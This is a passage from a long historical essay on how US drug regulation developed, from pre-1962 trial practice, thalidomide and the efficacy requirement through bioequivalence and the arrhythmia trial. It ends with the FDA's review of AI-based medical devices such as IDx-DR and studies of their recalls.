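After 1948 the method spread among people interested in it. Hill and American colleagues such as Harry Gold of Cornell drew up general criteria: formal rules for choosing patients, random assignment, double blinding, fixed doses and observations at regular intervals. The US Veterans Administration ran a study of tuberculosis drugs that lasted more than eight years and enrolled over 7,000 people, according to *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*. *As Depressing As It Was Predictable* reports that in 1957 the MRC set up working parties to plan cancer trials and put a statistician on each. By around 1960, according to Junod, companies were using increasingly sophisticated trials to win approval for some drugs, including the first oral contraceptives. A few of these trials included tens of thousands of patients.

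Most testing fell far short of this standard. Junod reports one expert's 1951 estimate that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. The estimate doesn't measure the quality of the other 55%, many of which would have compared patients without assigning them at random.

The FDA was not pushing companies very hard either. Just before the war, its scientists published an outline of good trial design and data analysis in the American Medical Association's journal, with a disclaimer that it was "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation". The 1938 Act allowed the agency to make rules for drugs still under investigation, but the agency did not use this power to regulate trials until 1961. Meanwhile, the medical association gave up much of its own checking. It closed the laboratory that tested new drugs and, in 1955, ended its seal of acceptance, so its journals could carry advertisements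 for drugs that its experts had never accepted.

The quality of company research became a public issue by accident. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, opened hearings on the drug industry to examine its prices. Companies defended their profits by citing the high cost of research, and the FDA's chief counsel, William Goodrich, later said that the industry had "stepped right into the bear trap". The committee then asked what the research consisted of.

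According to Goodrich, a company doctor would give samples to local physicians and ask them to write back. A typical reply was "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." He called the applications of that period "a bunch of testimonials". Eight patients are too few to reliably reveal even common side effects. If a drug harms one person in ten, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight will be harmed (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Without a control group, the letter is also no evidence that the drug helped, since the patients might have got along fine without it. Diabetics had sent similar letters to the maker of Banbar.

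Goodrich was an FDA lawyer recalling a fight his agency had won, so he may have picked the worst examples. But witnesses at the hearings were just as critical. Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". He also said that some companies skipped animal toxicity tests and went straight to human testing to save time and money, and he found it shocking that the FDA did not regulate experimental drugs before patients received them. A former medical director of Squibb, a large manufacturer, accepted the industry's point that most research fails, but objected that "they market so many of their failures".

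The streptomycin report was published fourteen years before the 1962 law, so anyone who wanted to run a randomised trial in that time could read how to do it. Most companies did not run them, because trials cost money, the law did not make companies prove that a drug worked, and letters from friendly doctors were often enough. Delaying the law further would probably have improved the best researchers' methods without doing much for the applications that reached the FDA.

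### A dozen medical officers and thalidomide

In 1960 the FDA had only about a dozen medical officers to review new drug applications, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* puts the number of applications at over 6,000 in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962, or about 470 a year after 1947. At that rate, each of a dozen officers would have received a new application every nine or ten days on average, and each application had a 60-day deadline.

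The government knew that the FDA was too small. In June 1955 a committee of 14 industry leaders and consumers, led by G. Cullen Thomas of the food company General Mills, recommended at least three times the staff and as much as four times the budget. Most of its recommendations on drugs concerned the review of applications, and many of these aimed to speed it up. The FDA reorganised its medical division in 1957. Expertise was also a problem. Junod writes that officials at the National Institutes of Health and the Veterans Administration knew more about running good trials than the FDA did.

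Frances Kelsey, a physician with a doctorate in pharmacology who had also studied embryology, joined the FDA in August 1960. Her supervisors gave her thalidomide as her first application because, as she later recalled, they thought it "a very easy one". The William S. Merrell Company had applied on 12 September to sell the drug as Kevadon, and its file included enthusiastic reports from Europe.

Kelsey worked with a chemist, Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Oyama. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she wanted hard data showing that the drug was safe, and the application lacked them. The long-term animal studies were too short, and the company had too little data on how the body absorbed and excreted the drug and relied on anecdotes in place of clinical data. Kelsey showed the file to her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, who called one section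 "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

The law gave Kelsey a way to hold the drug back. If a reviewer told a company within 60 days that its application was incomplete, the application counted as withdrawn. The company could resubmit it with more data, which started a new 60-day period. Kelsey did this repeatedly, while a Merrell executive, Joseph Murray, pressed her with telephone calls, letters and visits. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after long use of thalidomide. She asked Merrell about it, and then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company still had no good answer in November, when news of birth defects came from Germany.

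Kelsey and her colleagues had no test for harm to the fetus. They asked about ordinary gaps in the company's application, and because the burden of proof was on the company, its failure to answer kept thalidomide off sale in the United States for the 14 months it took doctors abroad to discover the injuries. British toxicologists had the same methods, but Britain had no agency with the power to refuse a drug until 1971, and thalidomide went on sale there. This is good evidence that licensing can protect people from a harm that nobody yet knows how to test for.

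Thalidomide could easily have been licensed. A busier or more trusting reviewer could have let the first 60 days run out, and Kelsey's supervisors would not have objected. The licence requirement also covered only sales. Merrell distributed more than two million tablets for "investigational use", which the 1938 Act left almost unregulated. Thousands of doctors received samples, and many gave them to patients without mentioning that the drug was experimental. Junod writes that more than a dozen American babies are believed to have been harmed as a result.

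### How far each field had got by 1962

| Field | In existence | In general use | Required by the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch tests for insulin and antibiotics | Yes | Yes | Yes, by specific laws from 1941 |
| Animal tests for poisoning | Yes | Yes, though some companies skipped them | Partly: the law demanded adequate safety tests but named none |
| Tests for harm to the fetus | As a small research field | No | No |
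| Pharmacokinetics | Yes, mostly as theory | No | No, though reviewers could ask for some data |
| Randomised controlled trials | Yes, since the 1940s | In leading hospitals and public programmes, but rarely by companies | No |

The claim that drug science was ready in 1962 is therefore strongest in the first column and weakens in the columns to the right. Regulators then had a better starting point than AI regulators have now, because they could name a method that would settle whether a drug worked. But the industry did not use that method, and regulators had too few reviewers trained to tell a good trial from a bad one.

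## 1962 to the 1990s: proof of efficacy is required before its methods are defined

Congress had argued over drug reform for years, but after the thalidomide disaster it passed a bill within months. President Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments of 1962, also called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, on 10 October. A company now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

The law also ended approval by default. Companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug, so a slow review now delayed its sale instead of allowing it. The FDA gained the power to withdraw drugs that lacked evidence of benefit and to set manufacturing standards. Researchers had to get consent from the people they experimented on, a rule Senator Jacob Javits had pressed for because of thalidomide.

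### What the law left undefined

The standard of proof, "substantial evidence", was less strict than it sounds. Junod cites a former FDA chief counsel who placed it somewhere between a scintilla and a preponderance. A new drug did not have to be better than existing ones, and the evidence did not have to convince every expert. But it had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, so letters from satisfied doctors were no longer enough, however many there were.

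Negotiators added that phrase in a last-minute compromise. The drug industry did not grasp its importance, but a lawyer at the FDA's parent department saw at once that it "gives us all kinds of power". The law did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled".

Congress had some idea of what it meant by a well-controlled study. Witnesses had testified that one needed at least a control group, random assignment and safeguards against bias, such as fixed criteria for judging whether a patient had improved. But nobody had written down how a reviewer should use these principles to judge a particular application, including whether a company could compare patients taking its drug with past patients, whether the doctors had to be blinded, and how many trials were enough.

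Companies got little help with such questions at first. The FDA's main guidance was the letter it sent when it rejected an application, so the first applicants learned the standard largely through rejection. Officials worried that they could not judge a trial's results neutrally if they had helped design the trial.

### Permission to test a drug on people

The FDA proposed new rules for experimental drugs in August 1962, before the law had passed, and issued them in January 1963. Before testing a drug on people, a company now had to file a notice that became known as an IND, for "investigational new drug". The notice described the drug, how the company made it, the results of animal tests, the planned human study and the qualifications of the people who would run it. The FDA could stop the testing for reasons that included false data, danger to the subjects, an unreasonable plan and failure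 to report adverse effects, according to Lemke (1979) in *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry*, a report for a Senate committee.

The 1963 rules also divided human testing into phases. Junod gives the typical sizes:

- Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers study how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises.
- Phase II involves up to a few hundred patients with the disease. It includes the first controlled tests of whether the drug works, often measured by symptoms or a surrogate endpoint.
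- Phase III involves several hundred to several thousand patients. It is meant to show whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and to supply the information for the label.

The phases limit how many people a harmful drug can hurt before researchers notice. If a drug injures one person in 20, a Phase I study of 50 people has about a 92% chance of including at least one case, and researchers can then stop before exposing thousands. They may not detect rarer injuries until Phase III or the years after approval.

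Here too the law came before the detailed methods. Companies had to test drugs on animals before testing them on humans, but the law did not specify which animal tests to do. Junod reports that a fairly standard set emerged within a few years. By the 1970s, if a drug was meant for long-term use, companies generally had to test it in two animal species, for the animals' full lifetimes, at the highest dose the animals could tolerate.

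### The Drug Efficacy Study

The amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. After a two-year grace period, the FDA could order these drugs off the market if they lacked substantial evidence of benefit. The agency did not have the staff to review the thousands of drugs involved.

In 1966 the FDA's new commissioner, James Goddard, contracted the work to the National Academy of Sciences and its research council. In *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*, the Academy describes how it recruited 180 specialists and divided them into thirty panels by type of drug. An order that July, which the Academy reprinted as *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966*, gave companies 60 days to send in their labels, about five to ten key references for each drug, and any unpublished data. The panels could also ask companies for more information,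 search the FDA's files, and draw on the medical literature and their own experience.

The panels judged each claim separately, because a drug might work for one of the diseases on its label and not for another. They used six ratings:

- effective
- probably effective
- possibly effective
- ineffective
- "effective, but", which meant effective with some reservation
- ineffective as a fixed combination, for products that mixed several drugs without good reason to think that each one helped

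The fifth rating, "effective, but", caused trouble. The Academy's archive contains a 1971 memorandum to panel chairmen on what it meant, and files from that year in which panels re-evaluated the drugs that had received it. Even specialists assembled to judge effectiveness had not fully agreed on their rating scale beforehand.

According to the FDA's history of its drug centre, the study covered more than 3,000 products and over 16,000 claims. The last panel reports arrived in 1969, but acting on them took much longer. By 1984 the results for 3,443 products were as follows:

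| Result | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 2,225 | 65% |
| Not effective | 1,051 | 31% |
| Still pending | 167 | 5% |

Nearly a third of the drugs that companies had introduced under the 1938 law had not been shown to work. The true share may be higher, because trials were often missing and the panels that reviewed the drugs could then rely on their own experience. *Cardiovascular Drugs*, a 1970 editorial in the journal *Circulation*, discusses about 300 heart and circulation products that two of the panels had reviewed. Many of the claims for these products rested on flimsy evidence, and several categories of drug had no controlled trials.

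The review also trained the reviewers. FDA staff published hundreds of critiques of the old studies. Robert Temple, who joined the agency in 1972 and later ran its drug evaluation office, called most of the studies "inadequate beyond belief". They often had no written plan and almost never had a plan for the statistics.

### Panalba and the definition of a controlled study

The FDA now had to get the ineffective drugs off the market, and some of them sold very well. Upjohn's Panalba combined two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin, in one capsule. Mintz (1969), in *FDA and Panalba*, reported that five of the thirty panels had examined such fixed combinations. The experts unanimously judged Panalba ineffective as a fixed combination. They also noted that novobiocin often caused rashes and liver trouble.

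A fixed combination should do more for the patient than its ingredients do separately. If tetracycline alone cures the infection, a patient who takes Panalba, Upjohn's mixture of tetracycline and novobiocin, faces the risks of novobiocin without added benefit. A trial can test the combination by giving similar patients tetracycline, novobiocin or both and comparing the results. Upjohn had not run such a trial. The FDA had certified the mixture as safe and effective in 1956, and the company had been selling it since 1957.

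In December 1968 the FDA announced that it planned to remove Panalba and several similar Upjohn products from the market. Upjohn sent letters from doctors, but said it had no new controlled studies and would need about two years to run one. The FDA revoked the certificates in May 1969, but a federal court in Michigan blocked the order until the agency had dealt with the company's objections.

Upjohn eventually submitted 54 documents. The FDA found only three partly controlled studies among them, none of which met its standard. The company also pointed to the drug's popularity: 23,000 doctors prescribed Panalba regularly, and patients had taken more than 750 million doses. In September 1969 the FDA rejected all this. On the same day it published rules that said, for the first time, what an adequate and well-controlled study was. A study needed:

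1. a clear objective;
2. a way to select patients that confirmed they had the disease, and to assign them to groups without bias;
3. a stated method of observing and measuring the results;
4. steps to show that the groups were similar in age, sex, length of illness and other treatment;
5. ways to minimise bias in recording and analysing how patients responded;
6. a control group;
7. a summary of the statistical methods.

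The control group could receive a placebo or a drug already known to work. Researchers could sometimes use past patients as the control group, for instance when a disease killed a high and predictable share of the people who had it, as childhood leukaemia then did. A study without a comparison did not count as evidence that a drug worked.

The rules left much to judgement. They did not specify a number of patients or a threshold for statistical significance, and they did not always require doctors to be blind to the treatment. Trials that compared a new drug with an established one were especially hard to interpret. If patients do equally well on both, the new drug may work, or the trial may have been too crude to detect a difference between any two treatments.

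The manufacturers' association sued because the FDA had not given the public a chance to comment on the rules. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch* (1970), the US District Court for the District of Delaware agreed and struck the rules down in January. But a month later, in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the rules correctly explained the law Congress had written, and that Panalba's sales and wide acceptance by doctors were not substantial evidence. The judges quoted Austin Bradford Hill, who had designed the random assignment in the streptomycin trial, as saying of traditional treatments that "there is no magical safety in numbers". Upjohn complained that it had lacked time for proper studies, but the court noted that the FDA had first asked for its evidence in October 1966. A two-year study begun then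 would have finished before the agency acted.

The FDA reissued the rules in May 1970, adding comparisons with untreated patients to the list of acceptable controls. The manufacturers challenged this version too and lost in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). In a 1973 case about the drug Lutrexin, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the FDA's general approach but allowed the drug's maker a hearing.

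It therefore took eight years for the requirement to get a secure definition. Missing science had little to do with the delay, since the FDA described its principles as ones that scientists had developed over years. Companies had resisted applying the principles to products that already made money, and the agency wrote them down when it needed to win in court.

### Why two trials

A company that wanted to keep an old drug on sale also had to show positive results from at least two studies, and the FDA came to expect two for new drugs as well. The usual statistical test allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Half of those false alarms will favour the drug, so a useless drug has about one chance in 40 of passing a single trial. Its chance of passing two independent trials is

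1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600

The one in 1,600 chance that a useless drug passes two trials is one of the few error rates in drug licensing that a reviewer can calculate in advance. It holds only if the trials are sound and the company reports all of them. A company that runs ten trials of a useless drug and shows the FDA the best two has a much better chance of success. Requiring two trials also gives some protection against mistakes peculiar to one hospital or research team. In 1997 Congress confirmed that the FDA could accept one trial if other evidence supported it.

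The FDA strictly applied the requirement to old drugs. By the end of 1971, it had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and had not found any manufacturer's evidence good enough to justify one. Few studies from before 1962 could have met the standard.

### Methods that came after the law

Other parts of drug testing were undeveloped in 1962. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, argue that modern drugs and systematic testing developed together. This fits the decades after 1962, when the FDA and outside scientists worked out several standard tests while the agency was already approving and refusing drugs.

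Thalidomide prompted the first of these. In 1966 the FDA issued three-part guidelines for testing a drug's effects on reproduction. In the first part, researchers dosed animals before and during mating to look for effects on fertility. In the second, they dosed pregnant animals while the organs of the fetus were forming, and examined the young for defects just before birth. They used at least two species, usually rats and rabbits, because thalidomide had shown that one was not enough. In the third, they dosed mothers late in pregnancy and while nursing. American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on a common version of the guidelines in 1993.

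The FDA's general guidelines of 1977 also excluded most women who could become pregnant from the earliest human studies. This protected fetuses but left doctors knowing less about how drugs worked in women. The agency changed the policy in the 1990s.

In the mid-1970s, FDA inspectors found serious faults, including unreliable records, in animal studies by a drug company and a large commercial laboratory. The agency responded in 1978 with another set of rules, which covered how laboratories must run safety studies and keep their records.

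Pharmacokinetics entered regulation mainly through generic drugs. Two tablets can contain the same amount of a drug but deliver different amounts to the blood, because one dissolves more slowly or less completely. The fraction of a drug that reaches the bloodstream is its bioavailability. Two products are bioequivalent if they deliver nearly the same amount of the drug to the blood at nearly the same rate.

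The experts on the efficacy review had noticed that chemically equivalent drugs might not have equivalent effects in patients, and the review's final report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), includes a paper on the question. In 1971 researchers found that different manufacturers' tablets of digoxin, a heart drug, could produce blood levels that differed as much as sevenfold. Digoxin is poisonous at doses not far above the useful one, so a patient who changed brands could be undertreated or poisoned. An expert panel told Congress in 1974 that existing standards did not ensure equivalence, and in 1977 the FDA issued regulations on how to test for it.

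In a typical test, a few dozen healthy volunteers take one product and later the other, in random order. Researchers take blood samples over many hours and plot the concentration against time. The area under the curve (AUC) shows how much drug the body received:

AUC = fraction absorbed × dose ÷ clearance

Each volunteer takes both products, so clearance should be about the same each time, and a difference in AUC mostly reflects a difference in absorption. Researchers also compare each product's peak concentration, which is sensitive to how quickly the product dissolves.

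The FDA tried several rules for deciding how close a generic drug must be to the original. One from the 1970s required at least three-quarters of the volunteers to have results on the two products within 25% of each other. Statisticians later showed that this was a poor guide. In 1992 the agency settled on the rule that became standard. Researchers calculate the ratio of the generic's results to the original's, with a 90% confidence interval (a range that reflects the uncertainty in the measurement). The whole range must lie between 80% and 125%.

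Suppose one product has a ratio of 95%, with a range from 88% to 103%. It passes. Another has a ratio of 90%, with a range from 78% to 104%. It fails, because the data do not rule out a shortfall of more than 20%. If a product's true ratio is as low as 80% or as high as 125%, it has no more than a 5% chance of passing. That is a known error rate, and it arrived thirty years after the 1962 law. It made the 1984 law on generic drugs much easier to apply, since that law let generic companies skip new trials of safety and benefit. (Whether a 20% difference is harmless is a medical judgement, and for a drug like digoxin it is a harder one.)

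Statistical guidance also developed slowly. Around 1980 the FDA examined a trial of Anturane, a gout drug, in people who had survived heart attacks. The published report described a large fall in sudden deaths, but the agency's reviewers refused the claim. They found that the researchers had classified causes of death inconsistently and had excluded some deaths after the fact, arguing that those patients should not have been in the trial.

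Excluding patients from the analysis can make an ineffective drug look effective. Suppose a drug does nothing, and 30 patients die in each of two groups of 500. If the researchers then exclude eight dead patients from the drug group and one from the placebo group, the count becomes 22 against 29, and the drug appears to prevent about a quarter of deaths. Researchers can avoid this by deciding on the analysis beforehand and counting all patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned.

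In the late 1970s the FDA worked with outside experts on nearly 30 guidelines for particular types of drug, such as drugs for ulcers, depression and angina. The guidelines described the trial designs and data that reviewers expected. Detailed guidance on the statistical part of an application followed in 1988, and an international statement of statistical principles in 1998.

### The people who did the reviewing

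The FDA had about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs in 1960. On 10 July 1966 Goddard swore in 65 physicians to work on the efficacy review, new applications, experimental drugs and reports of adverse reactions. The agency also began to use outside experts. Its first advisory committee, led by Walter Modell of Cornell University, helped it carry out the new law and deal with researchers around the country.

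The FDA still had too few people for some of its work. In 1969 it listed about 15,000 researchers who tested drugs on people. Herbert Ley, then commissioner, told the Senate that nobody could be expected to visit every one, and the agency usually inspected only when something looked suspicious. By then it had disqualified eleven researchers for faults that included filing false reports, substituting patients and, in some cases, being completely absent from their own studies. It later reinstated three of them. Another commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1975 that he still did not have "all of the right kind of people that we need".

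By 1994 the drug centre employed almost 1,500 people. That figure counts all staff, so it is not directly comparable with the dozen medical officers, but the growth was still very large. The FDA developed most of the expertise people now associate with it after Congress gave it the job of judging whether drugs work.

### Did the law delay good drugs?

Critics began to argue in the 1970s that the 1962 law had caused more deaths than it prevented. They said that patients in other countries were getting useful new drugs years before Americans, a delay known as the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known calculation in 1973. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it, and he concluded that patients had lost far more by having fewer new drugs than they had saved by not buying useless ones.

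Louis Lasagna, who had told Congress before 1962 how poor most drug trials were, became another prominent critic. He argued that FDA reviewers were too cautious because they would be blamed for approving a drug that turned out to be toxic, but not for holding back one that would have saved lives, since the people who died would not know it would have saved them. This is a serious objection to any licensing system, and better tests would reduce the problem without removing it.

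There is also good evidence that reviews were slow. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, looked at the 132 applications submitted in 1975. By the end of May 1979 the FDA had approved 69 of them, after an average of about 20 months, and only one within the six months that the law allowed.

Donald Kennedy, who led the FDA in the late 1970s, replied that much of the fall in new drugs had come between 1959 and 1962, before the law, and that the number of drugs offering an important advance had fallen slightly, if at all. According to Lemke, the FDA approved 23 drugs with a new active ingredient in 1978 and rated only five of them as important advances. Some people in the industry agreed that research had become harder after the discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s. A government review panel concluded in 1977 that the law might explain part of the decline, but that nobody had tested the other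 explanations well enough.

Delay also protected some people. The FDA had not approved practolol, a heart drug that went on sale in Britain in 1970. The drug damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later.

Another weakness of Peltzman's calculation is that he estimated the value of drugs largely from how much of them people bought, assuming that doctors would learn from experience to stop prescribing bad ones. Panalba's record makes that doubtful, since doctors prescribed it for twelve years and it belonged to a group of products that brought in $30 million a year. Doctors cannot easily tell that the second ingredient in a capsule does nothing when the first is curing the patient.

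In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and spend the money on more reviewers. The median approval time fell from about two years in 1993 to twelve months in 1998, while companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. Much of the wait at the agency had therefore come from a shortage of staff. The fees did not shorten the years that companies spent on trials beforehand, and that part of the critics' complaint is harder to answer. Nobody knows how many deaths the 1962 law caused or prevented overall, because we can't observe the drugs that companies would have developed without it.

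### A surrogate that failed

By the 1980s the FDA had experienced reviewers, defined standards for trials and two decades of practice, but it still approved drugs based on a measurement that turned out to be badly misleading.

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths, and doctors prescribed them widely. The FDA approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986 on evidence that they controlled abnormal rhythms, but it had no evidence that they helped people live longer.

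In 1987 the National Institutes of Health began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to find out. The researchers recruited heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. They first gave each patient a drug and admitted to the main trial only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so by the surrogate endpoint, the drug could help everyone in the trial. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo.

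The researchers stopped giving flecainide and encainide in April 1989. Patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months.

| | Flecainide or encainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. They suppressed the extra beats as intended but could also set off more dangerous rhythms. Doctors could hardly have noticed the extra deaths in their own practice, because heart attack survivors often die suddenly anyway. The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that part of the trial in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or suffered cardiac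 arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

The earlier studies of these drugs could meet every item in the 1970 rules and still miss the danger, because the rules covered how to make a fair comparison but not which outcome to compare. A link between extra beats and death does not show that removing the beats prevents death. To show that, researchers have to change the surrogate, in this case the extra beats, in a randomised trial and see whether the death rate changes too.

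Cholesterol proved to be a better surrogate than the one used to approve flecainide. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol. In 1994, a trial of another statin in 4,444 people with heart disease found that 8% of those on the drug died within about five years, against 12% on placebo. The FDA did not have this kind of evidence for either class of drug when it approved flecainide and the first statin.

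The FDA kept using surrogates after the arrhythmia trial. People with AIDS were dying while companies ran long trials, and activists had been demanding faster access to new drugs since the 1980s. In 1992 the agency issued rules for "accelerated approval", which let it license drugs for serious diseases based on their effect on a surrogate that was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then had to run further studies to confirm the benefit while the drug was on sale.

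## Since 2018: the FDA reviews medical devices that contain AI

In 2018 the FDA authorised, for the first time, an AI system that made a diagnosis on its own. By then the agency had judged trials against written rules for nearly half a century, so its handling of AI devices is a fair test of how well a mature regulatory science works on an unfamiliar product.

### One disease and two possible answers

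Diabetes can damage the retina, and more than 24,000 Americans lose vision this way each year. Treatment works best early, yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. An Iowa company, IDx, built a program, IDx-DR, to screen for this damage in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member photographs each retina twice. If the pictures are clear enough, the program recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening again in 12 months. According to the trade journal Retinal Physician, IDx-DR was the first authorised device to make a screening decision without a clinician also reading the image.

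To test the system, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care practices in the first seven months of 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the program after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of retinal thickness, and sent them to a reading centre in Wisconsin that drug trials had long relied on for grading. Three readers there graded each set of photographs without knowing the program's result. A contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the company away from it.

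| | More than mild disease, per the reading centre | No disease, or mild |
|---|---|---|
| Program's answer: refer | 173 | 65 |
| Program's answer: screen again in a year | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The program detected the disease in 87% of the people who had it (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled it out in about 90% of those who didn't (its specificity). The researchers had sought out some higher-risk patients midway through the study, and after planned statistical adjustments to account for this, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%.

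The researchers had discussed targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity with the FDA beforehand. The program beat both, but the sensitivity result was not decisive. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The main analysis also left out 73 people, 40 of them because they lacked a complete grading from Wisconsin. If the program had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

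An almost identical version of the program had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory study. A regulator relying on that figure would have expected the program to miss 3% of cases, but in the clinics it missed about 13%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to a stricter reference standard, inexperienced photographers and a less selected group of patients.

The FDA could license IDx-DR because eye specialists had already done most of the scientific work. They had a scale for the severity of the disease, a trusted centre to apply it, and guidelines on what to do at each grade. The trial measured accuracy as a surrogate endpoint and did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight. But good evidence already showed that finding this disease early prevents blindness. The FDA had no comparable evidence when it approved drugs for suppressing extra heartbeats in the 1980s.

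A regulator can also plan around the error rates. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 200 have the disease, roughly the rate among the trial's ordinary recruits. The program refers 174 of the 200 and misses 26. It also refers about 74 of the 800 people without the disease. A specialist sees everyone it refers, so the false alarms mostly waste time, and the disease can still be detected in the 26 missed patients at the next year's screening.

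All this applies to only one disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them would have gone a year without follow-up based on the program's results. The endpoint has still proved reusable within its limits. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a rival program for the same grade of disease in three studies with more than 1,200 patients.

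### Clearance without evidence of better outcomes

Most AI devices had an easier route to market than IDx-DR, which went through the "De Novo" process for new kinds of device. In that process, the maker has to show independently that the product is safe and effective. According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, the FDA's decision on IDx-DR let later devices of the same type use it as a "predicate", or reference product. They could then apply under the 510(k) process, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already authorised.

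Nearly all AI devices have gone through 510(k), which does not require a prospective study in people. A device can win clearance by resembling a second device, which won clearance by resembling a third, and perhaps none of them was tested on patients. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr et al., 2026) quotes a 2025 report from a summit held by the American Medical Association's journal, according to which clearance "does not necessarily require demonstration of improved clinical outcomes". By contrast, makers of new drugs have had to supply evidence of benefit from controlled studies since 1962.

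Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three had been tested in a trial whose main endpoint was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

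The figure of three is striking, but it probably understates the evidence a little. The researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any that a company had not listed there. They also counted diagnostic accuracy as a surrogate outcome, so even the IDx-DR trial would not meet their standard. Accuracy may be enough where doctors already know that the right diagnosis leads to a useful treatment. But a program that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate still needs evidence that its warnings help.

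### The recalled devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

Among recalled devices from private companies, 40% had no reported clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a new trial. The share was 78% for established public companies and 97% for smaller public ones. Devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

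The study also found that 79 of the recalls, or 43%, came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. One faulty device could account for many recalls, and about 97% of all the devices got through their first year without one. Many of the devices had also been on sale for only a year or two, too short a time for a late recall.

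The bigger difficulty is that companies chose which devices to test on patients, and those devices may differ from the untested ones in other ways. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, gives an idea of how much this matters.

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
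| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but devices that included hardware had nearly six times the rate of software alone. Once Ren and colleagues took account of this and other differences, the link with clinical studies became much weaker. For a typical device with hardware, their model puts the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. (The model also adjusts for problems that users and makers reported. Poor testing could itself cause those problems, so the adjustment may hide part of its effect.)

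A recall also depends on somebody noticing a fault. There are more chances to notice one in a widely used device from a large company than in an obscure device, and a program whose missed tumours go unnoticed may never be recalled. Together, the two studies are a reason to want more testing before sale, but they cannot show how many recalls it would prevent.

### Generative AI and the idea of an intended use

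By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, none used generative AI, which is software that composes text, images or speech in reply to open-ended requests.

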